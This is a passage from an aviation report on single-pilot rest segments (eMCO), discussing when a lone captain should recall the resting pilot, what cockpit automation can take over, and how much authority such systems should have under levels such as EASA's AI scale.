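Flight 236 shows that a second pilot can share a mistaken diagnosis. Both pilots were at the controls, so the accident gives no direct evidence about flying alone. It also shows why an alert's rank is a poor basis for giving a system authority. A system allowed to handle advisories by itself might have balanced the tanks and sent fuel to the leak, as the crew did.

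Certification has a similar limitation. Failure rates normally refer to a flight of average length, and the FAA cautions that a fluid leak may become critical on a longer one. A severity class fixed in advance could therefore understate the danger of a leak on an ocean crossing, where the next airport may be two hours away.

### Five questions for a cockpit with one pilot

Severity, urgency and task order help a crew in their seats, but they don't determine whether to wake a colleague or let a system act first, because they leave out who is present and how long the other pilot will take to return. The questions below are this report's own synthesis. No regulator has adopted them, and nobody has tested them in a simulator.

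1. What harm will follow if nobody does anything? The answer should cover likely later failures as well as the present one.
2. How long will it be before safe options disappear? An airport may pass out of reach long before the aircraft is in immediate danger.
3. Does a set procedure fix the response, or does someone have to use judgement? Recognising the problem may take judgement even when the checklist that follows does not.
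4. Can the pilot or system undo the action? Changing a radio frequency is easy to reverse, but fuel sent to a leak is gone.
5. Who present can do it? The pilot at the controls may have the skill but be too tired or busy, and a system may have the necessary control but lack information.

The time question has to include everything that happens between the call and the action. Waiting for a joint decision preserves an option only if:

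time to return and recover + time to brief and decide + time to act < time before the option disappears

In the earlier example of an ocean diversion, the captain had 25 minutes. If the first officer took 20 of them to recover, only 5 would remain to discuss the choice and turn. The captain should call her even if she cannot be ready in time, because there will be more to decide later.

The case for a joint decision is strongest when there is time to wait and the action needs judgement and is hard to undo. If the action follows a set procedure and is easy to reverse, the captain or a system can do it and tell the absent pilot later. Some dangers leave no time for either pilot to decide, so manufacturers already build aircraft that can avoid a collision automatically. When little harm can follow, the captain or system should let the absent pilot sleep.

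| Event | Harm if nobody acts | Time before safe options disappear | Procedure or judgement | Can the action be undone? | Who present can do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double hydraulic failure | Possible loss of control if another system fails | Minutes to secure the aircraft, longer to choose an airport | Checklist, then judgement about where to land | Some switch settings; a diversion becomes harder to reverse | Captain can begin; landing needs both pilots | Captain acts at once and calls |
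| Slow fuel leak | Engines stop | Perhaps an hour or two, shrinking as fuel escapes | Judgement to recognise it, then a procedure | Lost fuel is gone | Captain, with a system comparing fuel figures | Call as soon as the figures disagree; no automatic balancing |
| Spoofing with no alert | Aircraft strays from its route | Unknown until someone notices | Judgement to recognise it, then a procedure | Usually, by using another source of position | A system can compare sources; captain decides | System alerts captain; call if the position stays in doubt |
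| Worsening passenger illness | Passenger may die | Depends on the illness and the nearest airport | Judgement, with medical advice | A diversion is reversible at first | Cabin crew give care; captain decides | Call before the decision is urgent |
| Routine frequency change | Temporary loss of contact with the controller | Usually minutes | Set procedure | Yes | Captain or a system | Do not call |

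If an aircraft with three hydraulic systems loses two, only one is left to move the control surfaces. The display will show an alert, and the checklist will cover the first steps, which should not wait for the first officer. But the aircraft may need a longer runway and be harder to handle on landing, so the captain should call her immediately to give her as much time as possible to recover.

The fuel leak is harder because the answers change as evidence accumulates. A fuel imbalance alone may not justify waking anyone, but an imbalance with missing fuel does, even if the alert is still only an advisory. The captain has a reason to delay, because a faulty gauge could produce the same figures. But an unnecessary call only interrupts someone's sleep, while an hour's delay could put the nearest airport out of reach.

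Spoofing exposes a weakness in the test, since nobody will ask the questions unless something seems wrong. A second pilot might notice that the aircraft's track looks odd, so a lone pilot depends more on a system that compares the satellite position with independent sources, such as the inertial sensors that measure the aircraft's motion. Controllers may not notice the error either, because the aircraft can send them the same false position.

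A passenger's illness has no severity class and sets off no cockpit alert. The aircraft may be working normally, so the event is not flight-critical in the technical sense, but the crew may still have to divert. In the A350 simulator trials that Rutten and colleagues describe, pilots who expected a passenger's illness to increase their workload and recalled their colleague early had less work than those who called later. One pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport while alone, which came to light after the other pilot returned. The researchers say that an unplanned event needing substantial decisions should end the solo segment, but they give no detailed criteria because when to end it also depends on the flight and the pilot's state.

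A frequency change doesn't need a second pilot, and the old frequency usually remains available if the new one doesn't work. A system could make the change itself as long as it tells the captain, who is alone in the cockpit and might otherwise speak to the wrong controller.

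## Which of the missing pilot's tasks a system can do

When the first officer leaves her seat, the captain loses the person who changes radio frequencies, reads the checklist, helps with calculations, watches the instruments and speaks up when a decision looks wrong. She may also be the first to notice if the captain falls ill. Automation already does some of this work and could do more. Cross-checking is the hardest task to automate, because a system would have to recognise a bad plan as well as a wrong number.

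### What leaves with the second pilot

Automation can already take over part of the radio work. Controllers can send instructions as text through controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC). Rutten and colleagues suggest that eMCO may have to require it, since text reduces misunderstandings and could help the resting pilot catch up. A second pilot also overhears other aircraft on the radio, but the researchers cite evidence that this helps little in cruise and that a display could provide this information more reliably. The captain still has to decide what to ask for, and negotiating a diversion takes attention whether it is done by voice or text.

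When an aircraft detects a fault, its display can prompt the pilot through the procedure. Rutten and colleagues want eMCO aircraft to prompt each step and guide the pilot's hand. Such prompts might have shown the crew of Air Transat Flight 236 the checklist note they missed, but they would still have had to recognise the fuel leak themselves.

Computers are good at arithmetic, but they depend on what the pilot enters. If a captain forgot to enter a loss of braking power, the computer would calculate too short a landing distance. After the A350 simulator trials, Rutten and colleagues concluded that the aircraft should send the effects of a failure straight to the electronic flight bag, the device pilots use for such calculations. This would reduce the work and the chance of error.

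Alerting systems monitor for known faults without fatigue. They are less useful when a sensor gives a wrong but plausible reading, as in satellite-navigation spoofing. Detecting such errors depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness.

Challenging a captain's decision is difficult even for a human colleague. Becker found in *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making* that the captain was the pilot flying in most serious airline events between 2000 and 2020, which left the junior pilot responsible for questioning the person at the controls. Junior pilots may hesitate to correct a captain, but captains may also choose to take the controls in difficult conditions, so the finding does not prove that rank was the cause.

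| Task | What automation does now | What researchers have tried or proposed | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio work | Carries text between controller and pilot | Making data link compulsory for eMCO | Deciding what to request and negotiating it |
| Reading checklists | Displays steps for faults it detects | Prompting each step and guiding the pilot's hand | Recognising that the displayed fault has another cause |
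| Calculation | Works out speeds, times, fuel and landing performance | Transferring a failure's effects automatically | Noticing a plausible but wrong answer |
| Monitoring | Alerts the crew to known faults | Comparing the pilot's actions with expected ones | Noticing problems that raise no alert |
| Challenging a decision | Warns of some immediate dangers, such as terrain | Giving decision support on board or from the ground | Judging whether the whole plan makes sense |
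| Watching the colleague | Little of this | Sensors and tests of responsiveness | Noticing subtle illness or confusion |

### Cockpit assistants so far

In *Functional requirements for onboard intelligent automation in single pilot operations*, Cummings, Stimpson and Clamann (2016) held guided interviews with experienced airline pilots. The pilots described what they valued in a co-pilot and where co-pilots could fall short. They also discussed selection, training and the social effects of working with a system instead of a person. From these interviews, the researchers listed a dozen functions and capabilities that a system would need for one pilot to manage the workload.

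Asking about co-pilots' weaknesses was sensible, since a replacement need not copy them. But interviews can capture only what pilots notice and can put into words, so they may miss checks that experienced crews do without thinking. The list gives designers a target, but they still have to show that a system can meet it.

In *Toward Human–Autonomy Teaming in Single-Pilot Operations*, Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021) combined interviews, document analysis and evaluations by pilots. They studied single-pilot operations and also flights on which one pilot rests outside the cockpit unless the workload becomes high. They expect an autonomous system to take over many of the second pilot's functions, and they expect that crews will need to treat it more like a crew member. Airlines would therefore have to redesign procedures and the roles of people in the air and on the ground, as well as install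 the equipment.

Engineers have been building such assistants for decades. *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023) describes early systems, including the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), that compared a pilot's inputs with the state of the aircraft and checked for significant differences from what was expected. Their success was limited, largely by the computers available in the 1990s. A slightly later project, CAMMI, directed pilots to urgent tasks, removed clutter from displays and automated some lower-priority work, but did not control the aircraft directly.

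Li, at Cranfield University, evaluated an "intelligent assistant" designed to share tasks with the pilot during an engine failure or after a pilot becomes incapacitated. Four professional pilots took part, too few to establish how often the assistant would make a mistake. A regulator would need that error rate for each task separately. An assistant that misreads one altitude in 1,000 may be useful to an alert pilot who also reads the clearance, but dangerous to a tired pilot who has come to rely on it.

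### NASA's comparison of one and two pilots

A team at NASA's Langley Research Center measured what happens when a pilot is missing from a present-day cockpit. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that 36 Boeing 737-800 pilots, in 18 crews, flew an 85-minute route from Denver to Albuquerque in an FAA simulator without any new technology.

Every crew flew the normal route with two pilots. Six crews also flew it with the captain as the resting pilot, and 18 pilots flew alone from the start of the descent to landing. The researchers then introduced six kinds of failure, including a hydraulic leak, a fuel leak, unreliable airspeed readings and a rudder trim runaway, in which the rudder setting moves without a command from the pilot. Separate papers cover some of the failures, including *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, by Etherington, Kramer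 and colleagues, and *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues.

In the reduced-crew flights, the resting pilot sat in the cockpit wearing a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the flight. The other pilot could ask for help at any time, and the researchers controlled how the resting pilot returned to work. The recalled pilot had lost track of the flight but did not have to walk from a bunk, and the short flight left little time for deep sleep. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sleep inertia, and a real recall under eMCO would probably be harder.

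| Measure | Two pilots | One pilot resting | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' safety rating, normal flight | Completely acceptable or nearly so | Completely acceptable or nearly so | Unacceptable |
| Pilots' safety rating, after a failure | Reduced, but safety preserved | Generally unacceptable | Generally completely unacceptable |
| Workload after a failure | Lower than alone | Lower than alone | Significantly higher than in the other two |
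| Errors | Some | Some | More than with one pilot resting |

All the pilots landed safely. Those flying alone dropped many tasks when they became too busy, making errors or leaving out steps. Crews of two followed checklists more consistently and accurately than pilots in the other conditions, and kept closer to the intended flight path. The researchers had not finished analysing the errors when they published, so Werfelman gives no error rates.

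The safety ratings are the opinions of pilots whose jobs such changes would affect, but the differences in checklist use and flight path do not depend on opinion. After a failure, reduced crews had significantly less work than lone pilots but still judged the situation unsafe, so workload was not their only concern. A system that only reduced the captain's workload might leave the same concern about safety.

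The second pilot helped physically with a rudder trim runaway, which took considerable effort to control. The second pilot also brought knowledge. Some crews knew of Grand Junction, a suitable but little-used airport nearby, or realised that losing the generators would affect cabin pressure, which the checklist did not mention. An onboard system could easily store the airport's details, but it would need a model of how the aircraft's systems depend on each other to predict the pressure problem.

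One participant thought reduced crews would be acceptable if the absent pilot could return within 90 seconds. That might be possible for a pilot resting in the cockpit seat, but recovering from sleep can take 35 minutes.

Harris reports a similar pattern from trials in which one pilot flew approaches and landings in a simulated A320. Workload was not significantly higher in normal conditions, but turbulence and failures increased it, and the error rate rose too. Much of a second pilot's value therefore appears only when something goes wrong, so uneventful solo flights are weak evidence that a system can replace that pilot. The NASA team described existing automation as "strong, silent and yet brittle" and inadequate for reduced crews. They wanted systems that keep the pilot informed and adapt to the situation.

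### The accident record of the Cessna Citations

Simulator trials are too small to show how often accidents would happen. The American exemptions for certain Cessna Citation jets provide some evidence from real flights, although they involved business jets with no second pilot to recall. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives the agency's reasons for ending them in September.

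The FAA granted the first exemption in 1984. At the time, it had no data showing that one pilot in the Citations certified for single-pilot flight was less safe than two pilots in the larger models, and it expected the exemptions to provide more evidence. It later reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that the exempted jets had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified for one pilot.

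The FAA based this rate on the number of aircraft, not the hours they flew. If each exempted jet flew 400 hours a year and each of the others flew 200, the same risk per hour would produce twice as many accidents per aircraft among the exempted jets. The agency calls its assumptions about the number of pilots on board conservative but does not explain them in the notice.

The cockpits also differed. Some of the smaller Citations are allowed to fly with one pilot only if they carry extra equipment listed in the flight manual. The higher accident rate might therefore reflect the risk of flying alone in a cockpit designed for two. But the aircraft differed in other ways, and AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* describes the exempted jets as older models.

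Poor compliance makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The FAA found incomplete records, training on devices that the exemptions did not allow, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. In one category of training provider, 13 of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. Some pilots may have had accidents because they lacked the required training, and a second pilot or better equipment would not necessarily have made up for that.

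The FAA also cited two fatal accidents. In May 2025, a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing six people on board, six months after its pilot received an improper check. In December, a Citation flying without a qualified second pilot crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven people. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of either accident, so whether a second pilot would have prevented either one is unknown.

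AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reported that two industry groups asked for a delay of at least 90 days and complained that the FAA had not released the accident data. In late October, AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reported that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was open to further talks. Industry representatives suggested that extra training and an approved aircraft modification might make single-pilot flight acceptable again.

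AIN also reports that Bedford said the exempted jets had more than twice the accident rate of two-pilot operations. The FAA's notice makes a different comparison, between two groups that both flew with one pilot. The published figure also cannot show how much of the risk new equipment would remove.

### Why cross-checking is hard to replace

In a cross-check, one pilot independently confirms what the other has done or decided. Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to climb to 37,000 feet and the captain sets 39,000 on the autopilot. The first officer also heard the clearance, so she can catch the error whether the captain misheard the number or entered it incorrectly.

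A captain alone can check a setting only against memory. That may reveal a slip of the hand, but if the captain misheard the clearance, the setting will match the memory and both will be wrong. Tiredness can also affect the check as much as the original action. Rutten and colleagues accept that self-checking may work for some tasks but regard it as prone to error.

Software can make an independent check if it has a second source for the correct value. It could compare the selected altitude with a clearance sent by data link, the route with the approved flight plan, or a fuel entry with the gauges. If the clearance came by voice, the software would first have to recognise the words correctly, which adds a chance of error.

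Coverage matters as much as accuracy. For example, suppose pilots make 100,000 entries and get 500 wrong, half through slips and half through misunderstandings.

| Who or what checks | Assumed performance | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | Catches 90% of all errors | 50 |
| The same pilot | Catches 90% of slips and 10% of misunderstandings | 250 |
| Software, with self-checking where it cannot help | Software covers 70% of errors and catches 99% of those | About 79 |

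The software is more accurate than the colleague on the entries it can check, but it lets more errors through overall, nearly all of them in entries it cannot check. To match the colleague, it would have to cover about 82% of the errors.

Decisions are harder to check than entries. Software can confirm that an airport is open, has a long enough runway and is within range, but the airport could still be a poor choice for a passenger who needs a particular kind of hospital. In the A350 trials, the lone pilot's mistaken choice of diversion airport emerged when both pilots worked through FORDEC, a method in which a crew reviews the facts, options, risks and benefits, then decides, carries out the decision and checks the result. A system could prompt a lone captain to follow the same steps, but the captain might repeat the same mistaken assumption at each one.

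Rutten and colleagues require whatever replaces the second pilot to protect against errors at least as well. They think software could check some predictable tasks, but current technology cannot check every task and decision, and self-checking is too weak to cover the rest. By June 2025 they had found no technical or procedural solution. Almost all the pilots in the A350 trials also raised concerns about the missing cross-check.

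Harris is more optimistic, citing analyses suggesting that onboard systems could take over many of the second pilot's tasks, especially cross-checking and monitoring. These analyses examine how designers could redistribute the work, whereas EASA's researchers wanted evidence that the result would be as safe. Harris also expects the remaining pilot to judge whether the automation's actions make sense and to make decisions in unusual situations, which leaves open who would check the pilot's judgement.

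His stronger point is that human cross-checking often fails. Second pilots can introduce errors, and he cites figures in which poor crew coordination contributed to 23% of fatal jet accidents. Poor awareness of the aircraft's position was a factor in 27%, which suggests that the other pilot did not catch the problem. But accident figures leave out flights on which a colleague corrected an error in time. Without knowing how often that happens, regulators cannot say exactly how good a replacement must be.

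A person on the ground could provide some of the missing judgement. *Enhanced ground support* describes a framework, illustrated by four simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center, in which automation does much of the monitoring and verification. Ground staff would help the pilot assess abnormal events, and a ground pilot could act as first officer when workload or risk was especially high. The captain over the ocean might then get a second opinion on where to divert while the first officer is still waking up. This support would depend on a reliable communications link, and the captain would need time to explain anything the aircraft's data did not show.

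## How authority should change when a pilot leaves

Even if a system can shut down an engine, the manufacturer, airline and regulator must decide whether it may do so alone, only with the captain's consent, or not at all. Cockpit procedures mostly cover such decisions for two pilots in their seats. When the first officer leaves to rest, the captain needs more help from the system, but only the captain is left to notice if that help is wrong.

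### Dividing work between people and machines

Engineers call the division of tasks between people and machines function allocation. In a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what each did better. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement. Machines were better at fast, precise and repetitive work, at calculation, and at doing many things at once. A designer could use the lists to give each task to whichever did it better.

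Schutte (2015), in *How To Make the Most of Your Human*, objects that this approach makes poor use of pilots and may even handicap them. He would first establish why a pilot is needed, then allocate tasks to suit that role and use automation to compensate for specific human weaknesses. A computer can track fuel more accurately than a captain can, but a captain whose role includes deciding where to land has to follow the fuel closely enough to notice when a figure makes no sense. Under eMCO, the captain's role changes during the flight, because the captain also has to do a colleague's job for two hours and then hand it back.

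Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases a later version of their scale.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
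| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own logic calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a single number describes a whole cockpit badly. A system might collect the weather at every airport within range without anyone's approval, yet leave the choice of airport entirely to the captain. The first officer's departure could therefore justify more automation at one stage but not at another.

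### More need for help, fewer people to check it

Suppose a system makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. If each pilot independently catches 80% of the errors, two pilots let 4 through (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), and a captain alone lets 20 through. A captain who is tired, or who has come to rely on the system, might catch only half and let 50 through. For that captain to let only 4 through, the system could make no more than 8 errors in 10,000 proposals.

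The percentages are invented, and real pilots do not check independently. Two people reading the same misleading display may make the same mistake, as the crew of Air Transat Flight 236 did, so losing one pilot may matter less than the calculation suggests. But the calculation also leaves out the effect of letting the system take actions instead of proposing them. The captain then has only a few seconds to object, or must find the error afterwards, and will probably catch fewer errors.

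Captains without help make errors too, so giving the system more authority may be justified, but only if this prevents more captain errors than it adds uncaught system errors. The manufacturer has to measure both with one pilot in the cockpit, because results from a two-pilot crew would make the system look safer than it is.

### Three policies

The most ambitious policy is to give the system enough authority to cover the work the absent first officer would have done. The rationale is that one person can't do two jobs in an emergency, so the system has to do some of the work without waiting for the captain. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design* that an emergency that begins while a pilot is outside the cockpit will call for a system with more authority. They offer this as a design principle and acknowledge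 that their study does not fully explain how it would work.

The policy may make the captain less engaged as well as weakening the checks. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, a NASA-linked study of reduced-crew operations (RCO) and single-pilot operations (SPO), Matessa, Strybel and colleagues warn that too much automation could distance captains from the flight and make human error more likely. They would leave some tasks to the captain even when a machine could do them. Keeping the captain involved matters on a quiet night segment, since several captains in the A320 experiment believed they had nodded off while flying alone.

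A manufacturer could instead keep the system's authority fixed and add advice and checks. This suits a captain who has time to decide but nobody to check the decision with. The crew does not have to remember a new division of work when the first officer leaves, because the system's authority stays the same. AVweb describes one such product, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, as helping crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker. But reading advice takes attention. A captain who is dropping tasks needs someone to take over some of the work, and a captain who has fallen asleep will not read the advice.

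The third policy limits the system's authority to actions that are easy to undo and recalls the absent pilot early. It assumes that a human colleague is a better check than any current system and that there is time to fetch one. However, recovery from sleep can take 35 minutes, and the captain would have the least help during that time. Frequent calls would also deprive pilots of the rest that eMCO is meant to provide. An action that is easy to undo at first may also become harder to undo later. The captain can reverse a turn towards the nearer airport in the first few minutes, but later the aircraft may not have enough fuel to reach the farther one.

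An aircraft's policy can vary by task. Raising the system's authority makes most sense for set procedures where an error would do little harm, such as frequency changes. A diversion calls for judgement, so it is better for the system to advise. Before an action that is hard to reverse, the captain should get the colleague's agreement if there is time. Tasks can be sorted this way using the five questions about harm, time, judgement, reversibility and who is present, but this has to happen before the flight, when there is time to argue about it.

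### The Cranfield assistant

In the Cranfield University study introduced earlier, Saunders and colleagues gave an assistant a good deal of authority in a simulated Airbus A330 cruising near Heathrow. When the oil in one engine overheated, the assistant worked through the shutdown checklist and moved the controls itself. A countdown of 5 to 10 seconds before each step let the pilot interrupt, which corresponds to level 6 on the ten-level scale.

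The four participants were two military pilots, a commercial and test pilot, and a private pilot. Each flew six or eight scenarios. In some they sat at the controls and shared the checklist with the system, while in others they were out of the seat and the system carried out the whole checklist. Both versions simulated a lone pilot whose colleague was incapacitated. No participant was woken from rest, so the study can't show how a pilot would cope with waking to find an engine already shut down.

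The pilots had supplied the timings during the design work, but found them too short in the simulator. The aircraft was too high to hold its altitude on one engine, and they wanted to arrange a descent with air traffic control before finishing the checklist. The assistant continued anyway. It did not set maximum continuous thrust before the shutdown, and the aircraft drifted down from its assigned altitude without coordination with the controller. The order of the checklist could be wrong for the flight even if every step was correct.

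The assistant also created work for pilots. One said he could no longer act as pilot flying because he was reading the display and watching what the computer did. He worried that it would move the switch for the wrong engine. When the system left critical steps for him, he had to take over a half-finished checklist. Another participant said longer countdowns would not help, because pilots would spend the extra time staring at the timer. If a pilot intervened, the whole system switched off, so a captain who disagreed with one step lost help with the rest.

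In some scenarios, a voice described each action and the time remaining. The pilots feared that it would mask radio calls and delay urgent tasks. One found the voice calming but expected to miss what it said while concentrating on a radio call, and another liked it but wanted a way to silence it. The pilots generally preferred chimes, with speech kept for important events. Yet Saunders and colleagues conclude from the interviews that the narration improved the pilots' awareness of what the system was doing. They did not test a voice that stops for radio calls and reports only major steps, which might keep some of that benefit.

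The evidence is mainly four people's opinions about one failure, and the scenario hurried them more than a real oil temperature warning would. It is still a good reason not to assume that a system that does the first officer's tasks also reduces the captain's workload. The participants suggested a button to let the pilot start the automatic checklist when ready. Saunders and colleagues leave open how much authority the system should have when the pilot is out of the seat, which events are flight-critical, and which alerts can wait.

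### Who starts the change

A start button leaves the timing to the pilot. "Playbook" delegation, which Christopher Miller and Parasuraman developed, extends this idea. The pilot calls a "play" by name, as in American football, and the system fills in the steps within limits people set beforehand. A play for a diversion might gather the weather, calculate fuel, draft a route and prepare a message to the controller, then stop before sending anything. One short command can hand over a lot of work, but the captain still has to choose the right play. On Flight 236, for example, a play for balancing fuel would have made it easier to send fuel to the leak.

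A working agreement is a standing arrangement that sets out who does which task under which conditions, and what each must report. For instance, while the first officer is away, the system may change radio frequencies and must announce every change, but it may not alter the route. The captain has time to get used to the agreement because it takes effect when she leaves rather than when something goes wrong.

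A system could also measure the captain's workload and take over tasks when the workload gets too high, which would help a captain who is too busy to ask. Possible measures include heart rate, brain activity, eye movements and missed actions. Matessa and colleagues discuss such sensors for monitoring a pilot's health and errors. They expect pilots to resist wearing body sensors, and they think comparing a pilot's actions with a fixed script is often too rigid. The readings are also ambiguous, since a captain with a slow pulse might be coping well or falling asleep. If authority moved without the captain noticing, the captain and the system might both do the same task, or neither might do it.

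A fixed rule could tie the change in authority to something easy to observe, such as an empty seat. Airlines could train for it and regulators could test it, but it would not account for how tired the captain is. Pilots also may not follow it. In the A350 trials described by Rutten and colleagues, most participants had difficulty keeping to the recovery period for a newly woken colleague, and several called a fixed time artificial.

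It seems best to agree on ordinary help in advance, so that the captain knows what to expect. But that help should not depend entirely on the captain asking for it, because the captains in the A320 experiment were reluctant to wake their colleagues. When measured workload rises, the system could prompt the captain to call a play or wake the first officer, without transferring any authority. Fixed rules are most useful when the captain can no longer answer a prompt.

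### The departure briefing as a grant of authority

The manufacturers' conditions for starting an eMCO segment, as Rutten and colleagues report them, concern only the autopilot, failures, weather and airspace. They do not cover how rested the remaining pilot is or what the system is allowed to do.

If a condition for the rest period stops holding, the crew has to return to two-pilot operation. But the first officer cannot return the moment the autopilot disconnects. If the system's extra authority depended on the same conditions, the captain would lose that help just as the wait began. The rest period should end when a condition fails, but the parts of the arrangement that still work should continue until the first officer is ready.

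The pilots hold a transition briefing before one of them leaves. They review the aircraft's status, how the flight is expected to proceed during the segment, the procedures for abnormal events, and the state the aircraft should be in at the end. European rules provide little detail on what the briefing should cover. Guidance on controlled rest calls for an adequate briefing so that the other pilot can carry out the resting pilot's duties, but does not specify what to include. For crew changes on flights with extra pilots, Rutten and colleagues found no rules or guidance on the briefing.

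The briefing already gives the captain both jobs. It could also settle the system's authority:

- which tasks it may do and then report;
- which tasks need the captain's consent;
- which airport the captain will turn towards if the destination closes;
- which events will wake the first officer;
- when the arrangement ends.

The crew should be able to narrow the authority that the manufacturer certified for the system, but not widen it. For example, a captain who distrusts the weather data on a given flight could require the system to get consent for every route change, but two tired pilots should not be able to let it shut down engines to make their night easier.

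A longer briefing takes more time, but an incomplete one may leave the captain misinformed about the flight. After dozens of uneventful segments, crews might also recite the briefing without thinking. Showing the agreed limits on a display would at least mean the captain doesn't have to remember them.

### NASA's options for a smaller crew

Help can also come from the ground. Matessa and colleagues (about 2015) compare three ways of running a fleet with one pilot in each cockpit. With two pilots in each, 100 aircraft in the air need about 200 pilots and 5 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and monitor flights. Replacing every first officer with a person on the ground would save no staff and require more equipment. Replacing them all with highly advanced automation would roughly halve the number of people, but the systems might cost as much as they saved. The researchers favour a middle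 option that combines moderate automation with fewer ground staff, each supporting either several normal flights or one flight in trouble.

An eMCO flight still has its second pilot, so the ground helper might be most valuable in the half-hour before she can take part. The quality of the link limits what the helper can do. The paper gives a delay of 40 seconds for current links and a target of 0.3 seconds for full single-pilot operations. A 40-second delay is tolerable for discussing airports but too long for flying the aircraft. The researchers also warn that data-link messages lacked authentication, so a pilot could accept a counterfeit clearance. A system allowed to load clearances by itself could do the same, without a person to question a message that looked odd.

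They expect the captain and the automation to pass tasks back and forth as a good human crew would. The system should repeat a command, report that it is carrying it out, and report when it has finished. It should also warn the captain before it reaches its limits and explain the difficulty. They also consider checklist reading and cross-checks good candidates for automation. That seems optimistic given the later EASA research, which found no adequate replacement for the second pilot's cross-check.

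### One diversion with three crews

Suppose the aircraft is over the ocean when a message arrives that weather has closed the destination. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work.

| Stage | Both pilots seated | First officer resting | No pilot responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | System collects weather, runway and fuel data; first officer looks for gaps | System also compares sources and marks old data | System continues, and keeps trying to rouse both pilots |
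| Analysing it | System ranks airports; both pilots question the ranking | System shows its assumptions and when each airport will pass out of reach; captain questions them | System applies criteria approved before the flight |
| Choosing | Captain decides after discussion | Captain decides, with the first officer if she can be ready in time | System selects an airport |
| Acting | First officer enters the route; captain confirms it | System drafts the route and the request to the controller; captain approves both | System flies the route, signals an emergency and lands if equipped to |

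While the first officer rests, the system does more of the gathering, analysis and preparation, but decision-making stays at level 4, where the system suggests an option. Action is at level 5, where the system acts only if the captain approves. The captain should call the first officer as soon as the message arrives. If the nearer airport will pass out of reach before she recovers, the captain can turn towards the airport they agreed on in the briefing.

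When nobody responds, choosing and acting both jump to level 7 or higher. In one of Matessa and colleagues' scenarios, a lone captain becomes incapacitated and the radio link fails. The automation changes the transponder code to signal an emergency, informs the chief flight attendant, selects the nearest suitable airport, lands there and stops on the runway. In their simpler scenario for a reduced crew, a horn and flashing lights alert the resting pilots, who return at once and take control. This scenario leaves out sleep inertia, so the system might have to keep the flight safe for half an hour while a groggy pilot recovers.

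### EASA's levels for artificial intelligence

The diversion table would cover any kind of automation. EASA set out its own levels for artificial intelligence in Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, in March 2024. EASA (2026) lists a Level 0 below them in a paper for a September conference.

| Level | Division of authority |
|---|---|
| 0 | System gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
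| 1A | System augments what the person can do; the person decides and acts |
| 1B | System helps the person select a decision or action; the person decides and acts |
| 2A | System can select and carry out actions under full human oversight, with tasks divided in advance |
| 2B | As 2A, but person and system can redivide the tasks as they work |
| 3A | System decides and acts, with a person monitoring remotely |
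| 3B | System decides and acts with no human involvement |

At Level 2, EASA distinguishes the fixed set of tasks a system may ever perform from the tasks it has at a given moment. A Level 2A system could have one preset division of tasks for two pilots and another for a captain alone, which would suit a departure briefing. A Level 2B system could adjust the division during the diversion. In EASA's example of a 2B descent, the system manages speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim, and neither interferes with the other's task.

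Level 2 also requires that the user can override the system at any time. A captain alone in the cockpit can still do that, but if the captain stops responding, nobody there can, and the same software would work much more like a Level 3 system. The level therefore depends on who is present as well as on the software.

In Issue 02, EASA also said it would not initially accept components trained on labelled examples at the two highest assurance levels, which normally correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. A learned system that chose an airport and landed without a pilot would almost certainly be excluded. The restriction does not apply to conventional software, which engineers can check rule by rule.

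EASA is now turning parts of this guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2. AVweb reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

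Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. A blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight in the draft. In one, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In the other, a separate system replaces the watching human. The first would poorly suit a pilot asleep in a bunk, who could hear the alert and still be unfit to act on it.

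EASA's conference paper suggests that regulators ask applicants to say who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. On an eMCO flight, this is hard to answer even at Level 2, because the captain, who is in command of the aircraft, also takes rest periods and may be asleep when the first officer approves the system's choice of airport.

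## When the system may act without waiting for a pilot

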